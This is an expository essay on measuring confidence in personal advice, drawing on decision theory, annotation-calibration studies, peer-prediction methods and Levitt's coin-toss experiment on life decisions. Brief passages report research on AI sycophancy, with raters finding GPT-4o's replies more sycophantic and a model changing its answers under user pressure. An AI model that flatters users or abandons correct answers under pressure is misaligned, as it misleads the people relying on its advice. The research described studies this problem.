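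Pettigrew proposes that people decide on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as a chief executive decides for a company. The person uses their current beliefs about what will happen. They then value each outcome at a weighted average of what it would be worth to each of those selves if it came about. In the job example, let α be the weight on the self a year from now, and leave out past selves for simplicity. Then

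value of the new job = (1 − α) × 5.2 + α × 6.1 = 5.2 + 0.9α

Staying is worth 5.8 to both selves, so the new job is better only if α is more than two-thirds. Someone who gives both selves equal weight should stay.

This calculation leaves out the 4.9 in the table, which is what staying would be worth to the person after the new job had changed them, because if they stay, they never come to see it that way. "I'll be glad I did it" depends on comparing 6.1 with that 4.9, whereas Pettigrew compares what each option is worth to the person as they would be after choosing it. If the person instead averaged the two values of w and applied the result to both options, the new job would win whenever α was above one-third.

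Pettigrew suggests setting the weights by how closely the selves are connected, for example by shared memories and similar values. A future self with very different priorities then counts for less. In another of his examples, Aneri values police work at 2 now but would value it at 18 after adapting to it. She would value conservation work at 6 throughout. Despite this large increase in how much she would value police work, she should join the police only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

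The method assumes that a point of value means the same to each self, which is hard to verify. Its recommendation can also depend on how finely the person describes the outcomes. In one example, adopting a child is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. But if the person considers separately whether the child turns out introverted or extroverted, and allows for how their own feelings would shift as they found out, adopting is worth 0. Pettigrew's solution is to include in the descriptions everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Few advisers could do that, so their confidence in a recommendation would depend partly on how they described the outcomes.

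Part of the problem is still an ordinary forecast. A researcher can measure w before people take such jobs and again a year later, and score an adviser's probability that it will rise. If c is the probability that w rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the new job is better only if α × c is more than two-thirds. Even someone with an α of 0.8 should take the job only if the rise is more than about 83% likely. But recommendation confidence also depends on α, and a follow-up can't determine α because the earlier and later selves may disagree about how much each should count, even if both are fully informed.

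An adviser can give the reasons without hiding this disagreement in a single number: "By your present priorities, you should stay. If you go, you'll probably come to prefer it. How much should that count?" This is more honest than saying "70% sure", and it lets the client choose α.

Later approval is an even worse test when the adviser influenced the choice. In a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, Pettigrew discusses a concern raised by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein in 2019 that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led to an experience that changed their values.

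### When neither option is better

Even someone whose values never change may find that those values don't rank the options. Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* gives what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. Applied to a job offer, it runs as follows:

1. The new job is neither better nor worse than the current one.
2. The new job with an extra $1,000 a year is better than the new job without it.
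3. The new job with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the current one.
4. If the two jobs were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the extra $1,000 would have settled the choice. It didn't, so they aren't equally good.

The new job is therefore not better, worse or equally good. Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that they are similar in overall value but differ too much in kind for either to be better or for the two to be exactly equal. They are still comparable. A thimbleful of lemon sorbet is a worse dessert than a generous slice of apple pie, but a proper bowl of sorbet may be on a par with the pie.

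Chang uses cases in which people have authority over the judgment to answer the objection that the person simply doesn't know which job is better. Someone can taste the sorbet and the pie, find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier after adding whipped cream to the pie. They aren't missing any information about what tastes good to them. For careers, Chang relies on "practical certainty", which is enough confidence to act on given the stakes. This step is weaker because, as Chang accepts, practical certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are high, and a person who has never done the new job may be unmoved by $1,000 just because they don't know how they would like the work.

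If two jobs really are on a par, "I'm 50% sure you should take it" is the wrong thing to say. This case differs from one in which the adviser thinks w is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, so both jobs are worth 5.5 on average.

| | Adviser doesn't know w | Jobs are on a par |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the new job is better | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that staying is better | 50% | 0% |
| After a small pay rise in the new job | New job is the better bet | Still neither is better |
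| Value of learning more about the person's priorities | 0.3 points | 0 |

A client who hears "50%" may keep searching for an answer that doesn't exist. An adviser who suspects parity needs to report at least three numbers, such as a 10% chance that the new job is better, a 10% chance that staying is better, and an 80% chance that neither is better. Giving only the first number would sound like strong advice to stay.

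In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the same way as "redder", which explains these cases without a new relation between options. Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange and bluish purple is definitely not, but for some colours between pure red and bluish purple there is no definite answer. There are many ways to make a vague word precise, and on this view one option is definitely better than another only if it is better on all of them.

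Suppose that any w from 0.4 to 0.6 is an acceptable way to make the person's priorities precise. The new job is better for weights above 0.5, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely worse. A rise worth 0.3 points makes it better only for weights above 0.45, so this small improvement doesn't settle the choice, just as in Chang's argument. A rise worth more than 0.6 points would settle it.

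Broome once relied on a principle that would rule out parity, but now accepts that it has counterexamples. He still argues against parity, partly because the new job seems to come gradually closer to being better as the offer improves. In the example, the share of weights that favour it rises from a half to three-quarters and then to all. If the jobs were on a par, there would be a stretch in which the new job was not better, and it is harder to explain what would increase along that stretch. Chang objects that if the matter were merely indeterminate, people could reasonably settle it arbitrarily, which understates how hard such choices are.

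An adviser doesn't have to choose between the two views, because on both views there is no hidden fact for the 50% to estimate. In Broome's version, half of the acceptable weights favour the new job, but none of them is the true weight, so that share isn't a 50% chance of being right. Proper scoring rules can still test forecasts about how each job will go. Reasons-based confidence suits these cases best. "There are strong reasons on both sides, and a small pay rise wouldn't settle it" is accurate on either view, and an examiner can check it by adding the pay rise and seeing whether the advice changes.

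### When the question shapes the answer

Advisers usually find out what people value by asking them, but the answer can depend on how they ask. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments in which people chose between pairs of bets and later priced each bet separately. One bet in each pair had a better chance of winning and the other had a bigger prize. People who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, which they don't do when choosing.

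Slovic's later survey, *The Construction of Preference*, describes how such results undermine two assumptions, that preferences don't depend on how the options are described and that they don't depend on how the question is asked. The survey concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering.

In the job example, suppose a client's choices between imaginary jobs imply a w of 0.45, while the salaries they would demand for those jobs imply 0.55. The first value makes staying better, by 5.65 to 5.35, and the second makes the new job better by the same margin. An examiner checking the adviser's recommendation confidence would have the same problem, because repeating the adviser's question would probably confirm the recommendation, while asking the other question would contradict it.

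The priorities a client reports also depend on when the examiner asks. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If an examiner asks just after the client has decided, the client may express priorities that fit the decision unusually well. If the examiner waits a year, the new job may have permanently changed those priorities. To learn what the client cared about beforehand, the examiner should ask before giving the advice and, if the decision can wait, ask again a week later.

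People may still have real preferences. If rephrasing a question moves w by 0.1, someone with a w of about 0.8 will get the same recommendation either way. The advice changes only for people near 0.5, who would lose little by making the wrong choice. But the effect could be larger for unfamiliar choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants contradicted themselves about simple bets, which are much easier to understand than a new career.

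An adviser can allow for this by asking the question in at least two ways and treating the answers as a range. If the client has a settled weight but reports it imprecisely, further questions should narrow the range. If the range still includes 0.5 after many questions, the client may have no settled weight, and the adviser should say so instead of reporting 50%. Forecasts of events don't have this problem, but a forecast that the client will be "glad" in a year needs to specify the exact question the client will answer.

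An adviser who gives reasons can make better use of the inconsistency by showing it to the client: "When you chose between jobs you favoured security, but when you put a price on them you favoured fulfilment. Which do you stand by?" The client may form a preference only at that point, partly because the adviser asked. If so, their answer would be a poor test of whether the adviser had read them correctly, but it could still be a sensible basis for the decision.

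## Annotation studies: other people's judgments in place of a right answer

Asking a client about their priorities takes time, and the answer can depend on how the question is worded. Researchers who need labels for thousands of subjective questions usually ask other people instead. Several annotators judge each item, and the most common answer becomes the label. A model then counts as calibrated if its confidence matches how often it agrees with that label.

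### A perfect copy of the vote

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can fail this test even when its confidence exactly matches how people voted. The study used about 1,500 pairs of sentences, each with 100 votes on whether the second sentence was definitely correct given the first, definitely incorrect, or neither. In one pair from the same collection, a woman crafts a design on a loom, and the second sentence describes her as sewing. Of the 100 annotators, 35 chose "definitely correct", 34 "definitely incorrect" and 31 "neither". The label is therefore "definitely correct", and a model that gives this answer with 35% confidence looks badly underconfident.

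Baan and colleagues tested an imaginary classifier that gives the exact vote shares for every pair. Its top answer always matches the label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only 75%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference, 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained on the task, had an ECE of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than a classifier that matches the votes exactly. The collection was built to favour pairs on which people disagree, and the effect would be smaller on easier material. But requests for personal advice are probably closer to these pairs, such as the one about the woman at the loom, than to trivia questions.

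Their replacement compares the predicted shares with the actual ones, item by item. If f<sub>c</sub> is the probability that the model gives to answer c, and v<sub>c</sub> is the share of annotators who chose it, then

distance = ½ Σ |f<sub>c</sub> − v<sub>c</sub>|

The distance is 0 if the shares match and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE against the label | Average distance from the votes |
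|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, adjusted | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Exact vote shares | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The adjustment in the second row is temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfidence that makes all of a model's predictions less extreme by the same factor. It nearly eliminated the ECE but hardly brought the model's predictions closer to the votes. The worst errors shrank, but the predictions matched the votes almost perfectly on fewer items.

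*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes a model's uncertainty about its own errors from variation in how people label an item. When a model spreads its probability evenly, that could mean that every answer is plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction. If an AI adviser puts 50% on "leave", the first reading suggests that people in this situation make different choices, and the second suggests that the adviser needs more facts.

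The distance also needs many votes per item. With few votes, it rewards exaggeration, just as the unsquared penalty for forecasts does. Suppose 90% of people would call a post offensive, and five people chosen at random judge it. All five will call it offensive 59% of the time. A prediction of 90% is then off by 0.118 on average, while a prediction of 100% is off by 0.100. Baan and colleagues call their distance a proper scoring rule, which is nearly true with 100 votes per item but false with five. Squaring the difference between the shares would solve the problem.

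### Training a model on disagreement

Most datasets have far fewer than 100 votes per item. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used three datasets with about 18,000 items in total and three to six annotators per item. They trained two small models, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, to detect sarcasm, positive or negative sentiment, and offensive posts.

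In the first of two training phases, the model learns from examples to give a label, a short rationale and a confidence between 50% and 100%. Items on which the annotators agreed count for more in learning the label, while contested items count for more in learning the rationale, which should mention why people might disagree. In the second phase, the model writes several answers to each item and earns rewards for a good rationale, as judged by another AI model, and for a confidence close to the vote share. The confidence reward is one minus the distance that Baan and colleagues use, so it slightly favours overstatement when there are this few annotators.

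The table gives the average distance from the votes for Qwen 3.

| Training | Sarcasm | Sentiment | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.235 | 0.269 |
| Labels only | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Labels, rationales and confidence | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Full method | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.160 |

The full method was also one or two percentage points more accurate than training on labels alone. But most of the improvement in distance came from including rationales and confidence in the training examples, and the more elaborate steps added less.

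The model's training didn't carry over well to other questions. After training on sentiment, its distance on sarcasm was 0.301, about twice the distance after training on sarcasm itself. So there's little reason to expect a model trained on votes about offensive posts to predict how people would vote on "Should I leave my job?" Researchers would have to collect votes on personal questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) does this for moral dilemmas, comparing the share of people who call an action acceptable with the share of model answers that do.

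Even a model that matches the votes may have different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three leading models agreed with the majority's ethical judgments 88–89% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, but the models gave different moral grounds from the annotators. An adviser could therefore predict correctly that 60% of people would say "leave" for reasons that hardly any of them had in mind. Vote shares can't test reasons-based confidence unless the annotators also give their reasons. Agreement is also weaker where people are divided. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) finds that when less than 90% of annotators favour an option, even the largest models side with them only about 80–85% of the time.

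### Scoring people against one another

Votes are only useful if annotators say what they think, and someone paid per item may be tempted to guess. Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers without an answer key. It uses one person's report to predict another's, and pays the first person according to the prediction's accuracy (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016, *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*). The original version assumes that people's opinions are related, that everyone starts from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and that the organiser knows those beliefs.

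Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the last assumption by also asking each person to predict how others will answer. In an example from *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a reviewer says whether a journal should publish a paper and how likely other reviewers are to agree. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 out of 100 people say "leave", and the typical prediction was 25%. Each of the 40 scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while each of the 60 who say "stay" scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. People also score points for predicting the shares accurately. The scoring rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion can take it as a sign that the opinion is more common than others realise. The method guarantees this incentive only when the group of respondents is large.

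Prelec's paper was about subjective data, and its method can reward honesty about matters of taste. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page lists projects on artistic judgments as well as on chess and medical diagnosis. But if most people sincerely underestimate how hard it is to change careers, the method will reward them for reporting that mistaken opinion.

People can also game these methods. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no such method can always pay more for honest answers than it would if everyone agreed to swap them, saying "leave" for "stay" and vice versa. Swapping would take a lot of coordination, but some ways to cheat are easier, such as everyone always giving the same answer. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) cites experiments on peer prediction in which participants settled on dishonest strategies more often than on the honest one.

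Peer prediction does seem to track the right answer in AI models when one exists. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), models' scores rose with their accuracy, and larger models scored higher. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train a model not to give in to users. They sampled many answers to the same question from one model and treated each as if it came from a separate respondent. On true-or-false questions, the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

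Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the method works with the model's own belief, which may differ from the correct answer. Another problem in personal advice is that what looks like pressure can be information. A client who objects, "But I'd hate to leave my team," has told the adviser something about their values that may call for a different recommendation. A model that has learned to hold firm could ignore the objection when it should have asked about it.

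### Correcting for unreliable peers

The truth serum scores answers. Surrogate scoring rules, which Liu and Chen introduced, can score probabilities when the examiner has only an unreliable report of what happened. Suppose an adviser told a client that a new job had a 70% chance of lasting two years. The examiner can't reach the client, but a former colleague says whether the job lasted, and such colleagues are wrong one time in five.

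Let z be 1 if the colleague says that the job lasted and 0 otherwise. Let B(z) be the adviser's Brier penalty if the colleague is right, B(1 − z) the penalty if the colleague is wrong, and e the colleague's error rate. Then

adjusted penalty = [(1 − e) × B(z) − e × B(1 − z)] / (1 − 2e)

| Colleague's report | Adjusted penalty | Chance of this report if the job lasted | Chance if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
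| It lasted | −0.043 | 80% | 20% |
| It didn't last | 0.623 | 20% | 80% |

If the job lasted, the average adjusted penalty is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09. If it didn't, the average is 0.49. An examiner who knew the truth would have given the adviser these same penalties, so the colleagues' mistakes cancel out over many clients. The scores become much noisier as e approaches 50%, where the colleague's judgment is no better than a coin flip. Liu and Chen's general formula allows the two kinds of mistake to have different rates.

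Examiners rarely know the error rates, but Liu and Chen show how to estimate them from how often one, two or three peers answer "yes" to the same question. This requires several assumptions:

- Every question has a true yes-or-no answer, even if nobody can see it.
- Given that answer, one peer's mistakes are unrelated to another's.
- Each peer's answers carry real information, and their error rates are the same for every question.
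- The examiner has many questions and peers, and knows whether "yes" or "no" is more often the true answer.

On data from a forecasting competition, the resulting scores came close to participants' real Brier scores.

The question "Should I leave?" can violate the first two assumptions at once, and the calculation may still run without giving a warning. It finds the hidden yes-or-no factor that best explains why the peers agree. That factor is plausibly the truth in forecasting, but in personal advice it could be a saying the peers have all heard, such as "never give up a secure job". The method would then estimate low error rates for people who follow the saying, and an adviser could get an excellent score by repeating it with great confidence.

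### Calibration borrowed from a weaker model

Another approach uses a second model instead of a group of people. Training a language model to follow instructions and chat tends to make it more accurate but also overconfident, and the base model from before that training is often better calibrated. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, use the base model to correct the trained one without labels.

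In their example, two forecasters estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The strong one gives 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, which averages 40%. The weak one always gives 50% and is known to be calibrated, so half of the investments must double, and the strong one's forecasts are too low on average. Under the Brier score, the smallest correction that removes the conflict raises those forecasts to 20% and 80%. This lowers the average penalty by 0.01, no matter how the investments that double are divided between the two groups. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible only when two forecasters contradict each other, meaning that they can't both be calibrated.

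They tested the method on multiple-choice questions, with base models as the weak forecasters. On one general knowledge test, the results were:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.166 | 0.022 |

Accuracy stayed almost the same. Llama's ECE fell by about half, the smallest proportional drop, which Kong and colleagues attribute to its base model being a less informative guide.

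The method doesn't use the right answers, but it assumes that they exist and that the weak model is calibrated to them. Nobody can check that calibration for advice such as "you should leave", as they could for a prediction that an investment will double. A base model has learned to continue text that people wrote, so at best it might reflect how often people write "leave" in reply to similar messages. Correcting a better adviser towards that frequency could just make its advice more conventional.

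Checking confidence about outcomes is a more promising use. Suppose records show that 60% of people who make a certain kind of career move are still in the new job two years later. If an AI adviser's forecasts for a representative group of these people average 75%, they are 15 percentage points too high on average. The adviser could correct that average error without following up with its own clients.

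### Experts who preferred the AI's advice

Evaluators can also ask raters which advice is better, without measuring confidence. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, did this in two studies with 210 raters in total. They took posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. In the first study, 161 raters compared four replies to each post without being told who wrote them. The replies were the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and one each from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

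The raters ranked replies from both models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5, above the Reddit comments. They also rated the models' replies as more likely to be effective, more supportive and better tailored to the person. The gap between the models and Reddit widened when raters ranked the replies by long-term benefit. GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5 on almost every measure, but raters found its replies more sycophantic.

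The "experts" were teachers, recruiters, human resources staff, fitness trainers, counsellors and people in similar jobs, found through an online platform. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may not technically be experts. But they have experience giving advice, and their opinion of whether a reply is clear and respectful is useful, since people are unlikely to follow advice they find confusing or insulting.

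But the study measured perceived quality. Nobody checked whether the people who wrote the posts followed the advice or benefited from it, so the "long-term benefit" ranking is an untested forecast. The raters could also judge what the writers cared about only from the posts. This is less of a problem for questions about self-discipline, because someone who asks how to stop wasting their evenings has already decided what they want. The raters' preferences might be less informative about replies to someone who is unsure whether to leave a partner.

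The second study suggests that presentation mattered too. Another 49 raters compared replies that an AI model had edited, with or without suggestions from the first group of raters. The model's own edits to the Reddit comments increased their average length from 113 words to 317, and these versions ranked best overall. Versions edited with the raters' suggestions averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer versions may also have contained better advice, so length may not explain the ranking. When asked about long-term benefit instead, the raters ranked GPT-4o's replies with the model's own edits first.

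### What 60% of strangers can tell a client

Suppose 60% of strangers who read about a job offer say the client should leave their current job and take it. Suppose also that the strangers all accept the adviser's forecasts and answer according to their own priorities, so they say "leave" if w, their weight on fulfilment, is above 0.5. A client with a w of 0.3 should stay and one with a w of 0.7 should leave, but the vote is 60% for both. The vote shows how priorities vary among the strangers, while the right choice for each client depends on that client's own priorities.

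A vote can also be unanimous when the choice is close. If every stranger has a w of 0.55, the new job is worth 5.65 to each of them and staying is worth 5.35, so all of them say "leave". But the new job has a 40% chance of failing, and anyone with those priorities would then be worse off. The vote shows how many people think leaving is the better bet, but not how much better or how risky it is.

But 60% is the right recommendation confidence if the client resembles a random member of the group that voted, the voters have the facts right and answer by their own values, and the adviser knows nothing else about what the client wants. The adviser's best estimate is then a 60% chance that leaving is better for the client. Once the client says that security matters more to them, the relevant votes are those of people who would say the same, and few of them would leave.

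Annotators' answers also depend on how the question is worded. They answer "What would you do?" from their own priorities, but "What should this person do?" also makes them guess at the client's. Annotators who don't share the client's values can still help with the facts. Former employees, for example, may know how long people usually stay with the company, which is useful even to a client who wants very different things from a job. So it makes sense to ask them for forecasts rather than a verdict, especially since an examiner can check forecasts later.

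Narrowing the group to similar people leaves fewer votes but may still be worthwhile. Suppose only 10% of people who say they care more about security would take the job. A poll of ten such people would typically be off by about ten percentage points, while a poll of 100 strangers that came out at 60% would be off by 50.

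## Field experiments: what follow-up of real decisions can reveal

Strangers who vote on whether a client should take a job never find out how the job went, but researchers can find out by following people after they decide. However, people who take new jobs usually differ from people who stay, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what difference the choice made. The remedy in the theory of decision markets is to let chance pick the option. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) asked people to do this for decisions such as those about marriage or a career, and thousands took part, even though it had seemed too much to ask.

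### Letting a coin decide

Levitt's website opened in January 2013 and invited people to toss a virtual coin over a decision they were struggling with. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. The site collected 22,511 usable results in about a year. The most popular question on its list was whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), followed by whether to break up with a partner (1,686). Based on ratings by a separate group of people, ten of the decisions counted as important, including having a child and moving house, while diets and tattoos did not. Levitt surveyed the participants after two months and again after six. About 30% also named a friend or relative who could answer questions about them.

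Participants didn't have to follow the coin toss, but many did. After two months, about half of the people who got heads had made the change, compared with a quarter of those who got tails. With adjustments for age, income and other characteristics, heads raised the share who reported a change by 24.9 percentage points. The figure was 36.4 points for less important decisions and 11.1 for important ones. By six months the overall gap had shrunk to 21.1 points, so in some cases the toss had only made a change happen sooner.

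Levitt thinks many participants were so evenly torn that a small reason, such as wanting to help with the research, was enough to decide it for them. Others may have been glad to hand over a choice they feared regretting.

### Did changing make people happier?

After six months, people who had made an important change were about one point happier, on a ten-point scale, than people who hadn't. But people who made changes also tended to be younger, less educated and unmarried, and they may have differed in ways that nobody measured. The coin avoids this problem because it lands heads or tails regardless of who tosses it. Levitt's estimate is

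effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

If 100 people facing important decisions get heads and 100 get tails, the two groups will contain about the same number of people who would change whatever the coin showed, and about the same number who would stay put regardless. Around 11 people in the heads group change only because of the coin. If the coin affects happiness only through the choice, those 11 must account for the whole difference in happiness between the groups. Levitt's figures imply that the heads group was happier by about 0.24 points per person, or 24 points in total, which is a little over two points for each of the 11.

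| Decisions | Effect on happiness at two months (95% range) | Effect at six months (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04 (−0.23 to 0.31) | 0.48 (0.06 to 0.90) |
| Important | 0.55 (−0.42 to 1.52) | 2.15 (0.88 to 3.43) |
| Less important | −0.07 (−0.31 to 0.16) | −0.08 (−0.46 to 0.30) |

The published article describes the happiness scale as seven-point in some places and ten-point in others. The working paper, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), describes it as 1 to 10, which must be right because the average answer at six months was 7.06. The working paper also estimates the effect for important decisions at about one standard deviation, which is very large for a single decision.

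If people who can't decide are weighing their options correctly, those whom a coin toss can sway should do about equally well whether or not they make a change. They did better after changing, at least on important decisions, so Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious. In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), his rule of thumb is to make the change whenever you can't decide. An adviser could reasonably use this as a starting point for a client who is torn. The rule doesn't apply to someone who clearly leans towards staying, because the coin probably wouldn't have swayed them.

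The estimates for particular decisions are much less reliable. For quitting a job, the estimated effect at six months is 5.2 points, with a range from 0.7 to 9.7. The top of that range is impossible, because nobody can gain more than nine points on a scale from 1 to 10. For moving house, the estimate at two months is 56 points. Getting heads raised the share of people who moved by only 0.4 percentage points, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies noise. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that important changes helped on average than that quitting your job will help.

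### How far to trust the two points

Levitt recruited participants mostly through media connected with *Freakonomics*, his popular economics book and podcast, so they tended to be young, male, highly educated and well disposed towards his research. They were probably more willing to follow a coin than most people would be. It's less obvious that this would distort the effect on happiness. Levitt argues that if they were bad at making decisions and had put off plainly overdue changes, they should have been happier within two months, and they weren't.

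Many participants also didn't answer the surveys. The happiness estimates at six months use only 6,131 responses, partly because the experiment ended before some people's second survey was due. Levitt used the reports from friends and relatives to check who was missing. For important decisions, 86% of people whose friend said they had followed the coin answered the two-month survey, compared with 81% of those whose friend said they hadn't. He calculates that this difference in response rates could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at two months, and 25–30% at six months.

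The more damaging possibility is that happy people were especially likely to respond if they got heads, and unhappy people if they got tails. Levitt found no sign of this for important decisions, but the six-month check covered only 478 people and had a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so it could have missed a sizeable bias. He did find this pattern at six months for less important decisions.

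Some participants may also have lied about following the coin. At two months, 61% of those with an important decision said they had followed it, while their friends put the figure at 57%. False claims would make the effect on happiness look smaller than it is, because the same total gain would be divided among more reported changes. Friends also saw people who had made changes as happier, by about as much as those people did themselves. This is some evidence against self-deception, although people may also act happier than they are around their friends.

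Levitt's calculation assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the choice. But someone who gets heads and stays in the relationship anyway may feel like a coward, and someone who gets tails may feel relieved. Because the method divides by 0.112 for important decisions, a direct effect of 0.1 points on the average happiness of the heads group would shift the estimate by 0.9. The direction of the result seems more trustworthy than its size. The simple comparison between people who changed and people who didn't gave about one point, which also falls within the coin-based range.

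### Testing a predicted gain

An adviser could make a forecast that this kind of experiment can test, such as "If you take the job, I expect you to be one point happier in six months than if you stay." Calibration then means that, among people who hear a predicted gain of t, the average causal gain is t:

average of [Y(change) − Y(stay)] among people told t = t

Y(change) and Y(stay) are a person's happiness if they make a change and if they stay as they are. Randomly assigning people to one or the other can reveal the average difference for a group. To check whether an adviser's predicted gains are calibrated, an examiner needs a separate randomised comparison among the people given each prediction, just as checking a weather forecaster means counting how often it rained after each stated chance of rain.

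As with rain, a forecast can be calibrated but not very useful. Suppose an adviser had told all of Levitt's participants to expect a gain of 0.5 points at six months. The overall estimate was 0.48, so this adviser would look almost perfectly calibrated. An adviser who predicted two points for important decisions and nothing for the rest would also fit the results, and be far more helpful to someone thinking of quitting a job.

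The test needs a lot of people. Suppose 200 people get encouragement to take a new job and 200 get encouragement to stay. All of them have heard a predicted gain of 1.0. The first group ends up 0.2 points happier on average, and its members are 25 percentage points more likely to take the job. The estimated gain is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8, which looks close to the prediction. If happiness has a standard deviation of 2, as it roughly did in Levitt's experiment, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is

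1.96 × 2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.39

Dividing by 0.25 gives a margin of about 1.6 on the gain itself. The true gain could be anywhere from −0.8 to 2.4, so the result can't distinguish a prediction of 1.0 from a prediction of 0 or 2.

| Difference in uptake between the groups | Margin of error with 200 people per group | People needed per group for a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points (everyone complies) | 0.4 | About 120 |
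| 25 points | 1.6 | About 2,000 |
| 11 points (Levitt's important decisions) | 3.6 | About 10,000 |

These numbers are for one predicted gain. Testing five predictions about important decisions would take around 100,000 people. Measuring happiness beforehand and adjusting for it would reduce the number of people needed by only about a fifth, if it predicted later happiness as well as happiness at two months predicted happiness at six months in Levitt's data (a correlation of 0.465).

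Even a large experiment would test the prediction only for people whose choice the encouragement changed. An adviser may be right about the average client and wrong about those who will let a coin decide, or the reverse. Predictions about small, reversible choices are easier to test because more people comply, but people need advice least on those choices.

### Forecasting one's own actions and feelings

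Before the toss, Levitt asked participants how likely they were to make the change. Their answers were ordinary probability forecasts, which he could check without knowing what would have happened otherwise. On average, people gave themselves a 42% chance, and the most common answer was 50%.

The forecasts carried some information but were too extreme. For important decisions, each extra ten percentage points of stated likelihood went with a rise of about six points in the share of people who actually made the change. For less important ones, the rise was about three points. If the forecasts had been unbiased, it would have been ten. Of the people who were certain they would change, about 80% did so within two months after heads, and fewer than half after tails. As heads and tails were equally likely, fewer than 65% of them changed overall. The toss itself interfered with their plans, but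 it shouldn't have swayed people who were really certain.

Part of the error was about timing. At two months, people had made fewer changes than they predicted, but by six months they had made slightly more. The two-month forecasts were still wrong, but the later changes suggest that an adviser who hears "I'm definitely leaving" should trust the intention more than the date. Many forecasts about a career or a relationship depend on what the client will do, and an adviser who takes the client's word for that will be overconfident too.

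Advice also depends on predicting how the client will feel, which psychologists call affective forecasting. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) found that people overestimated how long they would feel bad after a romantic break-up, a failure to get tenure or a rejection by an employer, because they overlooked how well people come to terms with bad news. Someone who expects to be miserable for a year after a break-up will put it off for too long. This could plausibly help explain Levitt's result, although his coin-toss experiment didn't test it.

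People can predict how much they will enjoy an experience more accurately by asking someone who has already had it. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) had women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some of the women saw his photograph and a profile. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her own date with him, and their predictions were off by about half as much. A second experiment, on how students would react to another student's evaluation of them, had a similar result. Participants nevertheless believed that information about the event itself would be the better guide.

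An adviser could use this finding by collecting reports from people who took similar jobs, as Pettigrew recommends for choices that nobody can imagine in advance. An examiner could then check a forecast such as "People like you who made this move rated their happiness at about 7 a year later." The finding may not fully apply to career changes, though. The experiments used small groups of undergraduates, who probably had more in common with one another than two people considering a career change would. A speed date also lasts only five minutes, whereas a job that suits someone for the first month can wear them down over three years.

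### Acting on a chatbot's advice

People seem quite willing to act on advice from AI systems, which can give reasons for it, unlike the coin toss that shifted important decisions by 11 percentage points. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Participants spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with a chatbot, choosing health, careers or relationships as the topic. A control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone about their well-being and whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

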